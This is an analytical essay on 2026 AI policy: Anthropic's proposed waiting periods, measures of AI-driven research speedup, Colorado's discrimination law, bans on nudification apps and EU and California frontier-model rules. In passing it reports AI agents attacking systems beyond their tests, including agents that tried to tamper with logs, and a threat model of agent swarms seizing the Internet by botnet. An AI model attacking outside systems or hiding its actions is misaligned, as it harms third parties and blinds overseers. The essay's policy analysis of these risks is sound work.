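Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but thinks companies are giving less access than an employee would have, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

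Amodei published the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on November 30. It outlines a five-part law, which NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) describes in detail. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they sell. Government bodies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Regulators could stop the training or use of very capable models that fail safety standards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. Safety and alignment work would be exempt from this waiting period.

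Anthropic has started a 14-day version of the waiting period. It has also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that the company still released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, adds that Anthropic has since paused new general releases until it is better at detecting misuse. That autumn, Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

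Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which makes a law more likely than it was in September, though President Trump could veto it. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further and would permanently ban AI "too powerful for humans to control," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

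### Aaronson's questions, three years later

Scott Aaronson asked the signatories of the 2023 letter whether their reasons would have applied to almost any new technology. The central reason given in 2026, that AI systems could do AI research themselves, would not have. Machines have long helped people make better machines, and engineers have designed computer chips with software for decades, but people still did the research, so their number and speed limited the rate of progress. An AI system that did the research itself would remove that limit, which a printing press could not have done.

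Some signatories gave more generic reasons in personal comments beside their names. Laura Weidinger, a researcher at Google, wrote that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about how they introduce it. Her comparison implies that the same reason would have applied to electricity.

The 2026 letter still does not describe what the systems would do once people can no longer understand or control them. Amodei is more precise, naming an attacker, a method, the size of the harm and a date. He worries that within six to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the whole Internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He does not show how he arrived at the date, and because he wrote that a swarm *could* be capable of this, he would not be proved wrong if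 no such attack happened by then.

Aaronson's second question was why the pause should last six months. The 2026 letter avoids the problem by proposing no period at all. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, again without a calculation. His waiting period is easier to defend, because its length limits how fast the process can run. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it helps build the next, a chain of such models can have at most four links a year, even if building them takes no time:

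most links in a year = 365 ÷ waiting period in days

A 60-day wait allows six links and Anthropic's 14-day wait allows 26. Companies still need much longer than two weeks to build a frontier model, so the 14-day rule changes little now, and older models can keep helping during the wait. A longer wait would matter most if automated research became very fast, which is when Amodei thinks people would need it. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes his comparison with a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control. But the formula counts models, not how much each one improves on the last, so a company could partly make up for a long wait by making bigger improvements. The formula also doesn't explain why Congress should choose 60 days over 30.

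The third question, when it would be safe to resume, has only a partial answer. The waiting period ends on a fixed day unless a regulator extends it. Anthropic will extend its own six-week delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company itself decides whether it has done enough. The power to stop unsafe models depends on safety standards that nobody has yet written into law. Zvi doubts that the testing and risk reports would constrain companies, since a company could satisfy the rules with a report that revealed little. Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely, but Zvi sees no explanation of how he would find that out.

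Aaronson's last question was about people who ridiculed GPT until they declared it dangerous. The 2026 signatories build the models and think they are extremely capable, so that description doesn't fit them. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, wrote beside his signature that the laboratories are very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Amodei explains that he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of that time could not act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he argues, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wants to slow down now because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate.

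The companies' actions are harder to reconcile with their beliefs. Anthropic's leaders think the race is dangerous but continue to compete in it. The prisoner's dilemma partly reconciles the two. But Anthropic did delay a model without waiting for its rivals, and its shares rose 5% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors don't seem to have expected it to be ruinous. Companies can evidently slow down by weeks on their own, and the argument for coordination is about longer periods.

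### How much AI speeds up AI research

The parts of these proposals that are specific to AI all depend on the claim that AI accelerates its own development. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, because engineers who can write code easily will also write more of the least important code. The company also said that full recursive self-improvement was not inevitable.

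In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so outsiders should treat the 26% figure with caution. The increase is more informative, provided the ratings were equally generous in both months.

Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't mean that AI progress has become much faster. Suppose the work Claude now leads used to take 26% of the total time and now takes none, while everything else goes at the old speed. The research then takes 74% as long as before, which makes it 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so the true speedup could be larger, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic's own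 measurements therefore give only modest support to Amodei's claim that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. They don't contradict it, because the change might be smaller than a doubling or too recent to count as sustained.

AI can also speed up research without making progress self-sustaining. Imagine that researchers make 10 units of progress, the improved models then produce 5 more, those lead to another 2.5, and so on. The total approaches 20. AI has doubled the progress, but going further requires new work from the researchers. If each step instead produced at least as much progress as the one before, the process would continue without them. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, compared that point to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

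The mechanism exists but is still weak. This reasonably supports the letter's request, because international tools for slowing AI development have to be built before they are needed, and a share that rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months could change quickly again. It gives less support to the claim that the process is already close to running away. The disclosure rules in Trahan's bill would be useful whether the numbers rise or fall, because the public now learns them only when a company chooses to publish them.

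### The case against slowing down

Trump rejected the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins," as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A commenter under Aaronson's 2023 post had similarly argued that a pause in the United States would simply give China a six-month head start. The objection is serious because American companies, by Amodei's own estimate, are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. An extra year or two would use up all of it, unless Chinese companies slowed down as well.

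Amodei wants to slow China's AI development by restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft, while also seeking an agreement with Beijing. These aims are in tension. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described his essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, so the United States has room to be more cautious. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If Amodei would not, competition with China is not his main reason for rejecting a pause.

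According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example shows that a company can hold back a dangerous product without a law requiring it. But this approach depends on every company being equally careful, and Amodei argues, drawing on aviation and medicine, that one careless firm is enough to endanger the public. Zuckerberg's approach is adequate for dangers that stay with a company's own customers, but not for agents that break into other people's computers.

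Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks that if only rich companies could comply with the rules, those companies would be able to write them and shut out competitors. The complaint about officials is as generic as anything in the 2023 letter, since it also applies to those who certify aircraft or approve medicines. The complaint about competitors is stronger, because the head of a leading company drafted these principles. Rules for frontier models would not apply to a small firm that builds products on existing models, but they could stop it from becoming a rival to the leading companies.

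### What biologists paused

A 1974 call to pause some genetics research is a better precedent for both AI letters than the printing press. In July of that year, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The first kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not naturally have. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee advised only caution for a third kind, which put other animal DNA into bacteria, and other genetics research could continue.

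The committee wanted scientists to wait until they had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, after about seven months, scientists replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated danger, and continued to rule out the most dangerous ones. Many of the hazards later seemed much smaller than scientists had feared, and the US government relaxed its rules.

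In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for another narrow group of experiments, those that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air. Officials soon exempted some projects, and they lifted the pause in December 2017, when they introduced case-by-case review of such proposals. So even a narrow pause can last three years. But laboratories could tell from the description whether this one covered their work, and both pauses ended with rules for resuming research.

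The 2023 letter, by contrast, specified only a model size, as if biologists had suspended every experiment above a certain budget. An AI pause as narrow as the biologists' would specify an activity and the danger it creates. Amodei's waiting period comes close, since it would forbid only using a newly trained frontier model to improve the capabilities of its successors. It would not restrict medical research, products already on sale or the training run itself.

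Test results could also trigger a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers stop when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model, and notes that earlier calls for a moratorium were not tied to such findings. In a survey it cites, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Applied to the events of July, such a rule might suspend further training of any model whose agents attack systems outside their test until an investigation like the one METR proposed finds the cause.

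Biologists could more easily separate restricted research from other work, because a protocol lists the virus and the genes. AI research has no equivalent list. A model that finds a way to make training more stable has helped with both safety and capability, and a company in a hurry could label most of its work as safety. Evaluators inside the company could check the label if they can see the work as it happens. The government could also easily enforce the 2014 pause on research it funded, though it could only ask privately funded scientists to join. Frontier AI companies pay for their own training runs, so a similar pause would need a law, or an agreement that courts would allow under antitrust law.

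## Discrimination and fake sexual images: when a law should name AI

Most laws about AI deal with familiar harms, including discrimination and sexual images made without consent, rather than the future harms a pause is meant to prevent. Employers discriminated against women and Black applicants long before they had hiring software, and forgers used scissors and glue to put people's faces on naked bodies. Both concerns are therefore generic until someone shows what AI adds. Lawmakers in Colorado, Washington and Brussels have differed on whether the law should name AI.

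### Colorado's duty to look for discrimination

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend them money, rent them a home or treat them in hospital. Companies that made or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, defined as unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability.

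Much of the law set out procedures for finding discrimination early. The maker of hiring software would have had to tell employers how it had tested the software and what risks it knew of. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) notes that employers would have needed a risk-management programme. Larger employers would also have had to assess the software's effects every year. Anyone who discovered that a system had discriminated would have had to report it to the state's attorney general. An employer who sorted applications by hand would have had none of these new duties.

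Critics objected that discrimination was already illegal, whatever tool an employer used. Congress banned employment discrimination in 1964. In 1971, the Supreme Court held that an employer could break this law unintentionally by using a test that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and could not be shown to relate to the job. An employer can break it in the same way by using a biased computer program.

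The reply is that a ban does little for people who cannot tell that someone has broken it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program recommends 300 of 1,000 men for interview and 180 of 1,000 women. The women's rate is 18% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of 0.6. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. But each of the 820 rejected women knows only that she was unsuccessful, and may not know that software was involved. Only the employer or the software company can see both rates. An annual assessment would have required someone to calculate them.

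### What software adds to prejudice

A rejected applicant can't see into a manager's mind either, so AI decisions should be compared with human ones, which can be badly biased. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Those with typically white names drew 50% more replies than similar ones with typically Black names.

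Software is in one respect easier to test for discrimination than a manager is. An investigator can run the same résumé through a program twice, changing only the name, whereas a manager would notice the repetition. But the investigator needs access to the program, and its owner may refuse. The difficulty of proving discrimination by software therefore comes more from secrecy, which employers and software companies could end, than from the mathematics.

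A better reason for treating software differently is that many employers can buy the same program. Suppose that ten managers each have a 50% chance of unfairly rejecting an applicant, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If the ten employers instead use one program that has the same 50% chance of unfairly rejecting her and always scores her the same way, the chance is 50%. Each employer is as likely to reject her unfairly as before, but she is about 500 times as likely to be rejected by all ten. The real difference is smaller, because managers share prejudices and employers adjust their programs. Still, duties on the program's maker would address the problem, because one correction would help applicants at every employer that uses the program.

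*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) gives another argument for rules like Colorado's. Programs built to make one kind of decision raise similar problems of fairness and transparency whether they assess tenants, borrowers or job applicants, so one set of rules can sensibly cover them. It is harder to write one set of rules for a general-purpose model, which can also write children's stories and computer code, tasks that have little in common with hiring. Colorado's law largely avoided this difficulty because its duties depended on the decision, not on the size of the model.

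### Notices in place of prevention

The 2024 law never took effect. Legislators had already postponed it from February to June 2026 when xAI challenged it in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a court issued a temporary order blocking enforcement on April 27, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) reports that the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce the law while its replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, repealing the 2024 law weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

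The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. It also no longer depends on the term "AI". Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning any technology that processes personal data and computes a result, such as a score or ranking, that people use in decisions about an individual. This can include an old-fashioned statistical formula, but not calculators, spell-checkers or ordinary spreadsheets.

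A company has new duties when such technology affects an important decision by more than a trivial amount:

- Before using it, the company must tell people that it does so. A prominent public notice or a link is enough.
- Within 30 days of turning someone down, it must explain the decision and the technology's role in plain language, and tell the person how to find out which system and what kinds of personal data it used.
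- If the person asks, it must explain how to correct wrong data and offer a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision. It has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Makers of the technology must tell their customers about its intended uses, its known limitations and the kinds of data they used to train it. Makers and customers must both keep records for three years.

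These duties partly solve the problem of detection. A woman the program rejected will now learn that a program was involved, and might discover that it had her work history wrong. But her notice will not include the 18% and 30% figures, and the new law doesn't require anyone to calculate them. She would probably have to sue to get them. The right to correct facts doesn't cover scores and predictions, so if her history is accurate but the program undervalues it, she has to rely on the human reviewer.

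If she does sue, existing law against discrimination still applies. The new law confirms that using software is no excuse, and that courts can divide the blame between the employer and the software's maker according to their fault. It also cancels contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination. This is a useful addition to technology-neutral law, because the employer and the software's maker could otherwise blame each other.

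Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to correct the problem. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 40% of one employee's time. With that staffing, enforcement will depend heavily on complaints, and people who understand their notices are best placed to complain.

The law applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Because the first version never took effect, nobody knows how much discrimination its yearly assessments would have uncovered or what they would have cost.

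### From Photoshop to an app

AI has changed the problem of fake sexual images more than it has changed discrimination. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their six-step framework to these images and found a considerable marginal risk, even with existing image editors such as Photoshop as the baseline. A convincing forgery in Photoshop takes skill and time. With an image model, people without that skill can produce realistic fakes quickly and in large numbers.

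Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a town would like to make such an image. Two of them can use Photoshop well enough, and each needs three hours per image, so together they can make two in an evening. If all 100 have an app that makes one in a minute, they could make 18,000 in the same three hours. The harm can grow enormously even if the fakes are no better than before, because almost all of the increase comes from speed and from people who previously could not have made one.

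This comparison is easier to make than the one for biological weapons, where we don't know whether a model's instructions lead to a working weapon. A fake image is already the finished product, and the person it depicts can suffer humiliation or blackmail as soon as other people see it. It can be made from an ordinary picture on a school website, even if she has never taken or sent a naked photograph of herself.

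People can also make fake sexual images with general-purpose AI tools, not only with specialised "nudification" apps, which turn pictures of clothed people into nudes. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Users of an open-weight image model can remove its filters or train it further on pictures of one victim.

### Punishing publication or banning the tool

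In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. The crime covers real images as well as realistic forgeries made with AI, other software or any other technological means. The Act therefore mentions AI but is technology-neutral in effect, because publishing a forgery made in Photoshop is the same crime as publishing one made with an AI app.

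Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation fear that platforms will delete lawful pictures to meet the deadline. But 48 hours can be too long for victims, since other users may have saved the image by then. The act doesn't ban making a fake or selling the app that makes it.

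The European Union's new ban applies at that earlier stage. It is part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The ban prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material.

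Read literally, the ban might outlaw every image generator that someone could misuse. In April 2026, while it was still a draft, AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned about side effects for open-source AI and wanted to limit the ban to systems without adequate safeguards. Under the final regulation, suppliers break the rule if they intend the system to produce such material, or if it can foreseeably and repeatedly do so and they have not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Those steps might include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, or filtering its output. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how the supplier released the system, including whether it is open source.

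Users break the rule only if they intend to make the forbidden material. Cartoons, nudes of people who do not exist, images made with consent and certain medical uses remain lawful.

| Conduct without the person's consent | TAKE IT DOWN Act | EU ban on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real intimate photograph online | Covered | Not covered |
| Publishing a realistic fake edited by hand | Covered | Not covered |
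| Publishing a realistic fake made with AI | Covered | Covers the tool and its use, not the publishing |
| Making a realistic AI fake but keeping it private | Covered only if someone threatens to publish it | Covers the tool and its use |
| Selling a nudification app | Not covered | Covered |

The ban on use probably has a gap, because the AI Act generally does not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager at home who uses AI to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph may fall under other laws instead. European governments are introducing some of these laws under a 2024 directive on violence against women. By June 2027, they must make it a crime to share real intimate images without consent, or to make and share fake ones, when this is likely to cause serious harm. Like the American crime, this offence covers fake images whether or not the person who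 made them used AI.

The EU ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that removing images after the damage is done is not nearly enough (*Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, 2026). For most firms, the maximum fine for breaking the rule is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

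A day later, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular nudification websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, and the Commission is taking comments on its guidelines until January 8, 2027. But the figure does show that the ban will be hard to enforce against websites. A fine based on turnover deters Google much more than an anonymous website operator outside Europe, so app stores and search engines may matter more to the ban's success than the operators.

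### The law of the horse

Lawyers have had a similar argument about the Internet. In "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse" (1996), the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared Internet law to a course on the law of horses. Such a course could collect cases about people who sell horses, race them or get kicked by them. But he argued that students would learn more from studying the general law of contracts, property and injuries, because the principles that settle those cases have little to do with horses. He thought lawyers should likewise improve the general law and then apply it to computer networks. He also warned that lawmakers often make mistakes, especially when technology is changing quickly.

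Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in "The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach" (1999) that law is only one of four things that control behaviour. The others are social norms, prices and the physical or technical design of a place. For example, a ban on selling pornography to children is fairly easy to follow in a shop, because the seller can usually see that a customer is a child. Website operators in the 1990s could not tell which users were children, so the same ban was harder to follow online. Lawmakers might then have to require changes to the technology, such as browsers that signal to websites when the user is a child.

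We can use Lessig's argument to decide when Easterbrook's advice is enough. A general law works if it doesn't depend on something that a new technology removes. Laws against sexual forgery depended on the fact that few people could make a convincing one. Once anybody can, victims face far more images, and there are far more offenders for police and courts to deal with. Wang and colleagues recommend a similar check, in which regulators list the practical obstacles that existing laws rely on, such as cost, equipment and expertise, and then ask which of them AI weakens.

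Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, renews the case for general law. He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. It happened with printing, comic books and video games, and he thinks it is happening with AI. He argues that lawmakers can't know enough about a fast-changing technology to write detailed rules for it, that large companies will shape those rules to suit themselves, and that the rules will be hard to update. Meanwhile, he says, courts can apply the old principles of contract, injury and crime, because "fraud is still fraud." He accepts that technology sometimes requires changes to the law, but wants them to be "rare, modest, and general."

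Colorado's experience gives him some support. Legislators passed detailed duties, postponed them and repealed them within two years, while the old ban on discrimination survived unchanged. Sexual images are a harder case for him. Many American states had written their intimate-image laws for real photographs, so a victim of a fake might have had no clear remedy until lawmakers acted. The crime in the TAKE IT DOWN Act fits his advice fairly well because it covers every kind of realistic forgery. A ban on selling the apps that make these images doesn't fit his advice, and a court could not easily create one from the general principles he prefers.

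Rules that name a technology can also miss the harm. Wang and colleagues cite European rules on genetically modified crops, which target plants altered with recombinant DNA. Seed companies instead turned to radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, and these methods may be at least as risky.

The EU tried to avoid this problem in the AI Act by defining AI broadly, so that a company could not escape the rules by building its system differently. This makes the act neutral between kinds of AI, but not between AI and other tools. Legislators still had to revise it. Their first draft, in 2021, sorted systems mainly by intended use, so they had to add rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The act's original list of banned practices left out nudification apps. Legislators added them in the 2026 regulation, giving the apps' spread since then as a reason. So legislators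 can make a law neutral about methods and still fail to anticipate what people will do with them.

### Three conditions for naming a technology

Wang and colleagues think regulators should normally target uses and consequences. They would allow rules based on technical features only as a last resort, when three conditions hold:

1. Technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical for dealing with the risk.
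2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology and how people have set it up.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

Wang and colleagues wrote these conditions for technical proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for danger, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. Colorado's laws and the EU's ban on fake images depend on what a system does rather than on such a proxy, so the conditions don't strictly apply to them. But the paper's own examples go beyond its definition, and include a ban on facial recognition and a requirement that image generators block sexual pictures of real people. It seems reasonable to use the conditions to test any law that singles out a technology, though the test should be less strict for a law aimed at a harmful use.

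Discrimination fails the first condition, at least for the broad law of 2024. A technology-neutral law could make every large employer calculate how often it accepts applicants from different groups, whether people or programs choose them. A rule requiring explanations need not be specific to AI either. Federal law already requires lenders to notify applicants of the reasons for refusing them credit, whether or not software was involved, and Colorado's new law lets lenders use an expanded version of that notice.

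The second condition gives a mixed result for discrimination, which is serious and well documented but mostly doesn't come from AI. The 2026 EU regulation lists bias among the "specific risks inherent to AI systems", though bias in hiring existed long before AI. The problem specific to software is that one program can make the same mistake for many employers. That would justify requiring companies that sell widely used programs to test them, which is narrower than what Colorado first passed and more useful than requiring a notice.

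Nobody can yet say whether the third condition holds. The 2024 law produced no results to weigh against its costs, and the EU has postponed its rules for hiring software until December 2027.

Fake sexual images meet the conditions more easily. Neutral laws are a practical way to punish people who publish them, but not to prevent the harm, because a court can act only after someone has made the image and, usually, shared it. The harm is severe and already happening. Fakes existed before AI, but AI is largely why there are so many and why they are so easy to make. Wang and colleagues use these images to illustrate the second condition, because AI does the damage immediately, cheaply and on a large scale.

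The third condition depends on what else the system can do. Society loses almost nothing by banning an app that exists to undress people without their consent. Filters on a general image generator can block lawful art or medical pictures, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users have got around them. The EU's requirement of reasonable safeguards, rather than perfect ones, is sensible for companies that run their own models. It will achieve much less against open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Victims of images made with those models will still depend on laws against publication and on platforms that remove the images quickly.

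## Laws for the most capable models

A nudification app has one purpose, so legislators can describe it in a sentence. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, can write poems, plan a holiday or help someone break into a computer. Legislators who regulate such models have to specify which models the rules cover and which harms developers must guard against. The European Union and California have both done this, and their definitions leave out several worries in the 2023 pause letter.

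### Europe's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products other firms build on the models.

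The first condition resembles the test for an AI-specific risk, since a worry that would be just as serious without any advanced model doesn't meet it. "Specific to" is more naturally read to mean that the models' capabilities must create or increase the risk. It can't sensibly mean that only AI can cause the harm, because that would exclude biological weapons, which the act's preamble gives as an example.

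Under the act, high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard moves as models improve, like the baselines some AI companies use. Suppose a model released in 2026 can help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and much better models exist by 2028. The older model's capabilities might no longer count as high-impact, even though it is as useful to the criminal as before.

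A second test partly makes up for this. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold.

Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Companies don't have to sign it, but those that refuse must show in some other way that they meet the act's requirements. Signatories have to assess four risks:

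- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

The code therefore covers the pause letter's worry about propaganda, but in a narrower form. Its description of manipulation emphasises exchanges of several turns and influence that people can't reasonably detect. That description fits the experiments in which AI out-argued champion debaters much better than it fits a flood of false articles.

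Lost jobs and the power of company leaders are not among the four systemic risks. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the code's examples include threats to democratic processes and concentration of power. But each company first judges for itself whether its model poses such a risk, and few chief executives are likely to report their own power as one.

### California's threshold and its baseline

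California's law is narrower still. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law also requires developers to report serious incidents and protects employees who warn of dangers, but it does not ban any model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law.

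The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

1. It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
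2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition states most of the steps to a harm that some critics say nobody has stated. But because it is so precise, serious harms can fall outside it. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each (invented numbers), they would steal $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The second item also leaves out a hacker who directs a model step by step, although much of the concern about AI and cyberattacks is about people who use models as tools.

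| Worry | The EU code's four risks | SB 53's catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Inside, as harmful manipulation | Outside |
| Lost jobs | Outside | Outside |
| Power of company leaders | Outside | Outside |
| Loss of control | Inside | Inside, if the harm could be large enough |
| Biological weapons | Inside | Inside, if the harm could be large enough |
| Cyberattacks | Inside | Inside only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |

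The pause letter included the first four worries but not the last two, which suggests that legislators paid more attention to later research than to the letter.

SB 53 also sets a statutory baseline for judging risk. It excludes risks from information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks). A developer can therefore compare its model with libraries and websites, but cannot excuse it by pointing to a rival's chatbot. This prevents the gradual increase in risk that can happen when companies measure each new model against the last.

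The exclusion applies only to information, so the law still covers tailored advice, which probably matters more for biological weapons. It is less clear how the exclusion will apply as the Internet fills with text written by models. A developer might claim that an AI-written guide on an ordinary website is a source other than a foundation model.

The law is weaker on early warnings. It requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was physically hurt, so the attack probably would not have been reportable under that clause. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk, and it might have applied because the agents tried to tamper with logs.

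### Who may write these laws

In May 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. The bill exempted requirements in generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as other systems with comparable functions. For example, a state could still have used its ordinary consumer law against a company that cheated customers through its chatbot, but it could not have enforced a law like SB 53.

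The moratorium would have required states to rely on technology-neutral law, as the critics prefer, without adding federal duties for the risks that such law handles badly. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025. Senators had several objections, including the loss of state laws that protect children and artists, so the vote doesn't show that 99 of them thought AI needed its own laws. A second attempt, attached to a defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

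President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. The order doesn't repeal any, so its legal effect depends largely on whether the lawsuits succeed, though the threat to funding may discourage states from passing new AI laws.

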